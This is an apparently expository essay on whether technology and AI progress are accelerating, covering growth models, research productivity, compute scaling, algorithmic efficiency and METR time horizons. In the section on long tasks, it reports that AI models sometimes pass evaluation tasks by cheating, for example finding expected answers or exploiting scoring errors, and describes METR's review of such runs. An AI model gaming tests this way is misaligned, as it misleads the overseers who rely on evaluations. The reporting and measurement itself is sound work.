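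Roodman's tests provide some support for jumps. He fitted his model only to the data before a given date, simulated what would come next, and compared the results with the actual figure. World product in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier trend. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more of them.

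But jumps don't rule out another acceleration, and Hanson used them to predict one. If the next mode outpaces industry by about the same factor as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors, world output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson thought the change likely within the next century. A later revision, Hanson (2000), suggested a doubling time of days. A pattern with so few examples is weak evidence. Holden Karnofsky, who has used accelerating growth to argue that this century may be the most important in history, is also cautious, calling the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration driven by feedback in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

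### What happened after about 1970

Growth since about 1970 has not followed these curves, even if growth before 1800 did. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. This decline alone rules out the population hyperbolas for this period, because they require the growth rate to keep rising.

World product has held up better, but it has also fallen behind. On Roodman's curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, output would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. In fact, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Putting that rate into his equation moves the date of infinity to around 2070, and every further decade of steady growth would push it back by another decade. All four of his data points since 1990 were also low compared with what his model's simulations predicted from earlier history.

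Hanson's preferred fit also failed to match actual growth. It implies growth of a little over 5% a year between 2000 and 2020, rising towards a doubling every 6.3 years once industry is fully developed. Growth has not risen towards that rate.

The most likely explanation for the break is that people stopped having more children as they got richer. In Kremer's model, new ideas raise output, higher output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas. Once families respond to higher incomes by having fewer children, higher output no longer leads to more people. Slate Star Codex's *1960* dates the break to that year.

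Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the most plausible models have diminishing returns to research. In those models, growth stays exponential only if the number of people keeps growing exponentially, and becomes superexponential only if extra output produces extra people. The models therefore account for both the ancient acceleration and the lack of acceleration since 1880. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson observes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years.

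The modern record therefore doesn't refute Kremer's mechanism, but it shows that the mechanism needs a source of ideas that grows as output rises. For most of history, that source was people. Roodman and Davidson both take seriously the possibility that AI could replace people in this role, but the expected acceleration would then come from AI, so it isn't independent evidence that AI progress will accelerate.

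### The slowdown in productivity

World product includes the output of countries such as China that grew quickly by adopting existing technology. The leading economies are a better guide to how fast new technology arrives, and there the evidence for acceleration looks weaker. The economist Robert Gordon calculated in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that US output per hour rose by about 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970, and 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014.

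Gordon argues that the fast decades depended on inventions that could happen only once. Electricity, the car, running water and antibiotics changed nearly every part of daily life, while computers and the internet mainly changed communication, entertainment and office work. One objection is that official statistics miss much of the value of free digital services. Gordon replies that they missed even more of the value of the earlier inventions, which seems right for antibiotics at least. His figures are stronger evidence for the slowdown than for his explanation of it. *Draft for comment*, an essay for The Roots of Progress, contrasts him with the economist Tyler Cowen, who also thinks America has used up its easiest gains but considers the stagnation temporary.

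In 2005, the physicist Jonathan Huebner concluded that the rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873 and then declined. He took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology, counted how many occurred in each period, and divided by world population. He projected that by 2024 the rate would fall back to its level in the Dark Ages.

Huebner divided the number of innovations by world population, so his measure doesn't show whether technology as a whole is accelerating. World population grew about fivefold between 1873 and 2005, so innovations per person could have fallen by three quarters while the total per year still rose. Technological progress depends on the total, because people everywhere can use the same idea. Huebner's count also relies on one list of events, and historians may not yet recognize the importance of recent ones. If the list were reliable,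 his measure could show that each innovation now takes more people.

### "Ideas are getting harder to find"

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested that possibility with much better data. They start from an accounting identity:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The paper calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so that spending on laboratories and equipment counts too. Research productivity is progress divided by this number. For the whole economy, progress means productivity growth. For chips, it is growth in the number of transistors per chip, for crops, growth in yield per acre, and for medicines, the number of new drugs that US regulators approve.

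| Case | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s to 2010s | 5.1% |
| Computer chips | 1971 to 2014 | 6.8% |
| Corn | 1969 to 2009 | 9.9% |
| Soybeans | 1969 to 2009 | 7.3% |
| Wheat | 1969 to 2009 | 6.1% |
| Cotton | 1969 to 2009 | 3.4% |
| New drugs | 1970 to 2015 | 3.5% |

*Ideas are getting harder to find*, a short summary of the study, reports that research effort across the US economy rose 23-fold from its 1930s level while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Productivity growth is the product of the two, so it fell by nearly half despite the increase in research.

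The results for some of the smaller cases depend on how the researchers define effort. The crop figures above count only research on better seeds. If research on protecting crops from pests and weeds is also counted, the declines are smaller, and for cotton research productivity rises slightly. Research effort on new drugs rose ninefold, while research productivity fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007 and then recovered to a fifth. For cancer, years of life saved per clinical trial fell by nearly 6% a year from 1975 to 2006, but years saved per scientific publication hardly fell. These choices affect the individual figures more than the general pattern.

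Computer chips are the most informative case, because transistors are easy to count and progress was so regular. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but the work became harder. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Spread over 21 doublings, the 18-fold increase in researchers comes to about 14% per doubling, so the industry needed 14% more researchers each time to keep the next doubling on schedule. If it had kept its 1971 workforce, and difficulty depended only on how many transistors already fitted on a chip, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the last. The number of transistors would then have risen roughly a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three-millionfold.

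Progress can therefore stay exponential even as ideas get steadily harder to find, as long as research effort also grows exponentially. If effort had grown faster, chips could have improved superexponentially, and if it had stopped growing, progress would have slowed. The regularity of Kurzweil's charts may be due to companies continuing to hire more researchers. Research effort can outgrow the economy for a long time as the share of people who do research rises, but not forever, because that share can't exceed 100%.

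Whether ideas are getting "harder to find" depends on the choice of units. Bloom and colleagues count a doubling as the same amount of progress whether it adds a thousand transistors to a chip or a billion. If they counted the transistors added per researcher, research productivity would have risen enormously. But percentages are the right units for judging whether growth is superexponential. If a constant number of researchers can't sustain even a constant percentage rate, acceleration has to come from a rapid increase in research effort.

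### Is the problem with ideas or with growth?

If a firm spends more on research but grows no faster, it might be having fewer ideas or getting less growth from the ideas it has. Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy combines the two effects. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them by tracking the patents of every US firm for 45 years.

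They first found that firms' patents per unit of research input had risen. They then compared the growth of each firm's patents with the growth of its labour productivity, and found a positive relationship that stayed fairly steady. However, average firm growth after accounting for patents declined. Goldschlag and Ozimek, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, describe this decline as a trend common to all firms. They suggest that good ideas may be spreading more slowly from leading firms to others, that slower labour force growth may mean fewer start-ups, or that large companies may be using regulation and political connections to hold back competitors. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes a similar case, suggesting that ideas have become harder to sell.

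The obvious weakness is the use of patents to count ideas. Firms may file more patents per dollar because they have more good ideas, or because they now patent smaller ones and build up portfolios to defend themselves in court. The steady link between patents and productivity is some evidence against the second explanation, since if patents had become trivial, each should add less to a firm's growth than before.

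A harder problem is that many of the most valuable ideas help firms that didn't invent them. A new material or programming method may raise productivity across the economy. If such ideas became rarer, all firms would grow more slowly, and the slowdown would appear in their common trend even if each firm's own patents were as useful to it as before. Fort and colleagues attribute this same pattern to something other than ideas. Their data are good evidence that individual firms still benefit from their own research, but weaker evidence that the economy's supply of ideas has held up.

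Their result also does not undermine the chip example, because transistor counts involve neither patents nor sales. Both studies could be right, since particular technologies may be getting harder to improve while some other change in the economy weakens the effect of new ideas on growth.

The two explanations have different implications for adding researchers, including artificial ones. If Bloom and colleagues have found the main constraint, enough extra researchers should raise growth again, though each would contribute less than the last. Goldschlag and Ozimek argue that if Fort and colleagues are right, even millions of AI researchers might not automatically bring a productivity boom, because many firms would still be slow to use the new ideas.

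## Do faster chips and more spending make AI improve faster?

If accelerating technology makes AI improve faster, it most likely does so through computing, since every AI system runs on a computer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5x a year for six decades. If cheaper computing were enough to improve AI, AI should have improved steadily throughout that time.

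AI research went through two "AI winters", when funders gave up on the field and progress slowed. The first lasted from about 1974 to 1980. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British research council that AI had delivered little of what it had promised, and Britain stopped funding most AI research. The US military's research agency also cut its AI funding. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. It fell again from about 1987 to 1993, after companies found these programs expensive to maintain. Computing power per dollar grew 1.5x a year, so it rose about elevenfold during each winter.

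Cheaper computing even helped cause the second AI winter. Many expert systems ran on expensive machines designed for the programming language Lisp. By 1987, ordinary workstations could run the same software for much less, and the makers of Lisp machines lost their market.

Moravec, who had based his forecasts on the price of computing, attributed the slow progress to slow computers. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote in a 1998 paper, most AI programs ran at about a million instructions a second, because laboratories had used falling prices to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Chess fits his account, since a chess program can use extra speed to search more positions, and the best programs improved through both AI winters. But many other AI programs were collections of hand-written rules, and a faster computer would only have produced the same poor answers sooner. Cheaper computing therefore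 helps AI only if researchers buy more of it and have methods that can use it.

### When spending overtook Moore's law

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network they trained in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The basic design dated from the 1980s, but until soon after 2010 researchers lacked the computing power and the labelled pictures to train a network this large.

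Developers then increased their use of computing much faster than its price fell. Training compute has grown 4.4x a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, which attributes most of the growth to higher spending. Over 14 years, that is a billionfold increase. Price improvements alone, at 1.5x a year, would have produced about a 300-fold increase. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* makes the same comparison using doubling times of five to six months for training compute and about two years for Moore's law.

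Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors could switch faster without overheating the chip. After that, clock speeds stalled at a few gigahertz, and chipmakers had to add more processors working side by side. Moore's law was also slowing by 2015, when Intel said that its interval between generations of chips had stretched from two years to about two and a half. These limits affected AI less than most software, because training a neural network consists mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which thousands of small processors can do at once. Designers of AI chips also gained speed by using less precise arithmetic. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that better transistors no longer provide all of the improvement, and that more of it now has to come from arithmetic, memory and software.

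The steep rise in training compute came mostly from companies spending more, so it was not a continuation of Kurzweil's curve. Companies can keep increasing their spending only while they have the money.

### What more compute buys

Developers were willing to spend so much partly because the results were predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. Lu starts from the standard version:

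L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited resources, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are positive constants.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget C has to choose between a larger model and more text. With the best choice, the formula becomes

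L = E + K/C^κ, where κ = αβ/(α + β)

The exponent κ is small. In a 2020 study by OpenAI it was about 0.05, and Ord works out the consequence in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Halving the error requires doubling the compute 20 times, which is about a millionfold increase. Halving it again would take another factor of a million. (OpenAI's fit left out E, so in that case the rule applies to the whole error.)

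Broader measures of capability show the same pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one number for each model, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They model capability as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b represents the quality of the methods and k is about 0.168. Suppose that methods stay the same while compute grows 5x every year. Each year then adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 points. The table compares this with a developer whose growth factor itself doubles every year.

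| Year | Compute growing 5x a year | Gain that year | Compute with a rising growth factor | Gain that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.27 | 5 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.27 | 50 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.27 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.27 | 40,000 | 0.62 |

In the first case, compute grows exponentially and capability rises linearly. Capability accelerates on this scale only if the developer raises the growth rate of compute, improves methods at a rising rate, or finds a method that gets more out of each doubling, which would increase k.

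The exponential rise in METR's time horizon doesn't change the conclusion. Ho and colleagues found that a fixed gain on their scale multiplies the time horizon by a roughly fixed factor, so steady exponential growth in compute gives the horizon a constant doubling time. Something would still have to speed up for the doubling time to shrink.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. This is close to the longer trend of 4.4x a year, so compute has grown exponentially, with little sign that the growth rate is rising. The largest training run in Epoch's estimates, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

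Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at 2.5x a year. That rate has held since 2024 and is slower than during a surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Spending is consistent with this figure. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to *Financial Times* figures reported by Tom's Hardware. If each dollar also buys 1.5x as much computing as the year before, this 77% rise in spending would buy about 2.7x as much computing in total. The match is only rough, since these companies also buy land, buildings and equipment for other purposes.

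The largest training runs cannot grow at 5x a year indefinitely if chip supply grows at 2.5x, because the share of the world's chips they use would double every year. Starting from 1%, the largest run would need all of the world's chips within seven years. Developers have partly avoided this problem by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year and could last a full year around 2029. Epoch considers runs longer than that unlikely, since a developer could instead start later with better chips and methods. If runs stopped lengthening, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x.

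### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a model that needed 90 units of compute last year needs 30 now. Researchers disagree widely about the rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments will be able to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x a year.

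The figure of 3x comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. Using the scaling law for N and D, the researchers assumed that each parameter and each word of training text became exponentially more useful over time, and estimated the rate that would explain the models' actual errors. The study covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses improvements in later stages, including the training that produces reasoning models.

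The calculation also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, it can attribute the effects of better methods to compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the study, reports a critic's argument that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

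Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods using three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same methods to train models of different sizes within each family, so the differences in capability show what compute alone contributes. The researchers subtracted this contribution from the progress of frontier models and attributed the rest to better methods. Their central estimate for methods was 6x a year, but the result depends heavily on the family. The first two gave 5x and 4x. The third, Llama 3.1, gave 20x because extra compute helped less, so more of the progress was attributed to methods. The full range was 1x, meaning no improvement, to 50x.

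The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, its author found the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate of decline across the levels was 16x a year, and a weighted average was about 60x.

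That average depends heavily on one capability level. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the full version on LessWrong, reports a rate of 30,000x a year for that level, based on six models released within eight months. Leaving it out while keeping the author's other weights reduces the average from 57x to about 25x. A commenter objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 had used unusually large amounts of compute for their capability, which made their successors look efficient. The author removed both models and still got 44x, with the median unchanged at 16x. He also doubted the 60x figure himself, and expected about 20x over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

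MIRI measured how fast developers catch up, which is easier than leading. A developer who is catching up knows from the start that the goal is achievable, and can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Efficiency at the frontier cannot have been improving 60x a year, because on Ho and colleagues' scale that alone would raise capability by 0.69 points a year, and frontier models were gaining only 0.55 points a year from methods and compute combined.

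Another measure is how much compute a finished model needs to reach a fixed score on a test. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relies mainly on this measure, using a test of graduate-level science. After allowing for better hardware, the compute needed fell by about 3.2x a year. Pooling this figure with three estimates based on training gives about 2.5x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several other estimates of 3x to 4x, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some concern training and others concern the price of using a model.

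Whether progress is accelerating depends less on the exact rate than on whether the rate is rising. A constant rate of 3x or 60x would produce steady gains on a capability index, though at very different speeds. The estimates are so uncertain that a doubling of the rate would be hard to detect.

### Better methods may need more compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where past gains in efficiency came from. An earlier estimate implied that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers replaced the modern components of a small language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Together, the changes they tested this way gave less than a tenfold gain.

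Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes whose benefits increase with scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI reports that in an experiment, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The other change came in 2022, when researchers realized that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the total gain of about 3,360x that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

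Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas could therefore be the growing benefit of a few old ones. If developers stopped adding compute, that part of the improvement would stop too. The evidence is thin, however, because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusion concerns models trained with 10²³. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and suggests that better training data was responsible. The essay's best guess is that efficiency improves 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

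*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which improved methods work only with ever larger training runs, so capability stagnates once compute stops growing. The paper also suggests that this stagnation might be avoidable. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were preparing for them. With a fixed amount of compute, they might look for different methods, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

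Compute could also affect how quickly researchers find new methods, since they need it to run experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this link in its model. Because compute and METR's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill et al. infer that the two growth rates are proportional. A slowdown in compute growth would then slow progress in two ways, by limiting the size of training runs and by delaying the discovery of better methods. The model assumes that an explosion driven by software alone can't happen, so it isn't evidence against one.

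### What could slow the growth by 2030

If training compute keeps growing 5x a year, the largest runs in 2030 will use roughly 3,000 times as much as today's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. With Grok 4 as the baseline, that would be about 1.5 × 10³⁰ operations.

Electricity is one obstacle. The energy a run needs is its compute divided by its efficiency, the amount of compute each unit of energy provides. If efficiency doubles every two years, as in Lu's baseline, energy per run would still rise about 550-fold in five years. If the run also lasted four times as long, a run that draws 200 megawatts today would draw nearly 30 gigawatts, about 6% of average US electricity use. If efficiency doubled every year instead, it would draw about 5 gigawatts. Supplying 5 gigawatts seems possible by 2030 if developers spread a run over several sites, but supplying 30 would require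 many new power plants and transmission lines, which often take longer than five years to plan and build.

TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside them. A new factory costs billions of dollars and takes several years to build and bring up to full production. Manufacturers have to commit the money before they know whether demand will last, so they are cautious about building for growth of 5x a year.

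Text is limited too. Under the rule developers adopted after 2022, model size and training text should each grow roughly as the square root of compute, so 3,000 times the compute requires about 55 times the text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Fifty-five times that is over 800 trillion, which may well exceed the usable text on the public internet. Developers can generate text with existing models or have models practise on tasks with checkable answers, but it is unclear how far these methods can replace text written by people.

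Money may run short first. If the four companies' investment kept growing by 77% a year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of US GDP in 2025. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth will slow well before investors reach their spending limit, because larger projects take longer to complete and investors unsure of their returns will prefer to build in stages and see how each product sells.

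### Ord's case for a slowdown

Ord argues that progress from scaling has to slow because the resources it requires grow so much faster than its results. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, people would expect 70 times the resources to bring an improvement, and would see the need for such increases as a sign of a poor method. Ord accepts that capability has risen impressively over time, but he objects that the return on each unit of compute is probably getting worse on most measures.

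Ord adds in *The Scaling Paradox* that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3 each year, but each further gain still requires multiplying compute by as much as before. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this is only partly right. The change from LSTMs to transformers improved the scaling exponent, so each doubling of compute brought a larger gain than before. The post-2017 changes they tested had almost no effect on the exponent, which supports Ord's claim for the recent period.

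In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a forum discussion hosted by Toby Tremlett, Ord divides scaling into three kinds: spending more on pre-training, on reinforcement learning, and on running the finished model for longer on each question. He thinks progress from pre-training is already slowing, partly because there isn't enough good text. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it uses as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again, but it works best where a computer can check the answers. Running the model for longer raises the cost of every use.

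Ord roughly estimates that scaling will contribute about half as much to progress as it has since 2020. He expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. The best models have so far kept improving at the same steady pace on Epoch's index, but that doesn't yet test his main prediction. He also acknowledges that developers may find a new kind of scaling, and progress could then continue as a series of S-curves, like Moore's law.

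### Can efficiency or revenue fill the gap?

The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that developers have twice found a new way to scale and may do so again. Even if they don't, the post projects that efficiency will improve 3x a year and hardware 1.4x. Together these would multiply effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) by ten every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy.

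That would be fast progress, but slower than today's. The table shows the yearly gain in capability for different rates of growth, calculated with Ho and colleagues' formula.

| Growth of training compute | Efficiency improves 3x a year | Efficiency improves 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 2.5x a year | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 1.4x a year | 0.24 | 0.36 |

With the reply's own figures, the yearly gain falls by nearly half, from 0.45 to 0.24. The yearly improvement in efficiency would have to rise from 6x to about 21x to make up for the loss of compute growth. Lu likewise thinks repeated efficiency gains are necessary to keep scaling going, which is a weaker claim than saying they will make it accelerate.

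OpenAI has made a different argument, that better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better models. As evidence, it published charts showing its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. Ord doubts that the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue. Revenue depends on competition, prices and how many people have yet to subscribe, so it would be a strange coincidence if it rose in exact proportion to compute. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He also doubted that the trend would last, but it doesn't seem to have ended yet. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, up from just over $20 billion at the end of 2025.

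Even if OpenAI is right about the cause, the result need not be acceleration. Suppose that revenue is proportional to C^p, where C is the company's compute, and that the company spends a fixed share of revenue on adding more:

dC/dt = sC^p

If p is 1, as OpenAI's charts suggest, compute grows exponentially and capability rises steadily. If p is below 1, the growth rate of compute falls as the company expands. The growth rate rises, making capability accelerate, only if p is above 1. Ord accepts that revenue could rise faster than compute, since a system that can do most human work would be worth far more than one that only helps with it. Falling chip prices would also help, because each dollar of revenue would buy more compute. But customers would have to pay for this growth, and their budgets grow only a few per cent a year unless AI makes the whole economy grow faster.

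## How fast have AI systems improved on the main measures?

More compute and better methods matter to the argument only if they produce better systems. Most claims about how fast AI is improving rely on two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Frontier models improved greatly on both between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and late 2026. But by mid-2026 METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well, so the recent pace of improvement is harder to measure than the long-run pace.

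### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks from those fields as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. A model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

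METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. One way to write the curve is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 0.8, which works out at h/4^(1/b).

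METR's paper introducing the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported 80% horizons roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies that b is about 0.86. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon would then succeed at 12-minute tasks four times out of five and at eight-hour tasks about one time in seven.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. A model can also succeed consistently at some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently at others. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours at the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

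### From minutes to hours

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The first four rows of the table come from that release. The last two are later METR results reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
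| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered them by up to 20%, so the January values for the newest models are somewhat too high. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the pace since 2023.

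The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

These periods overlap, so the figure for 2019 onwards includes the faster recent years. It also uses old estimates for models released before 2023, which METR did not retest.

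Much of the difference between the two columns comes from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimate for the original GPT-4 by 35% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement but acknowledges that it may measure a slightly different trend. The confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure, which deserves the least weight because it is based on the shortest record. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026, gives doubling times of 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023, so the correction and the newer models hardly changed the longer trends.

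A doubling of the horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* drops METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. It finds that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon doubled about four times between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and three of those doublings fell within the 2-to-30-minute range. Growth in the horizon therefore probably exaggerated how much models improved in those two years.

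### Long tasks and cheating

Of the 228 tasks in METR's January set, only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. If all 31 took about eight hours, then by the formula above a model with a 16-hour horizon would pass about 20 of them and one with a 32-hour horizon about 24, so a doubling of the horizon would depend on about four tasks. Since May 2026, METR's tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

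Models can also pass a task by cheating, for example by finding the expected answer or exploiting an error in the scoring program. METR searches the records of each test for signs of cheating, has people review the suspicious runs, and changes the scores where necessary. Its estimate for a model is lower if runs with cheating count as failures than if they count as successes. The difference is small if cheating is rare, but METR's three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how they treated cheating.

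The highest of these figures is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, which would take about 20 months at the pace since 2023. A few disputed runs on the longest tasks can therefore change the estimate by more than a year's measured progress, and nobody can tell from these figures whether the trend sped up or slowed down in mid-2026.

METR has since replaced the overstretched tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue to improve exponentially.

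### Half the time, or four times out of five

Most employers would not delegate much to an assistant who fails half the time. If the curve above held at very high reliability, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of under four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

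On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice between them affects the horizon's length but leaves its doubling time about the same. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, argues that this is untrue of real work. Using data that AI companies released about their own staff's use of AI, Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively.

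Some of that gap is unsurprising, because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might work up to ten times as fast. A constant gap would leave the growth rate unchanged. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

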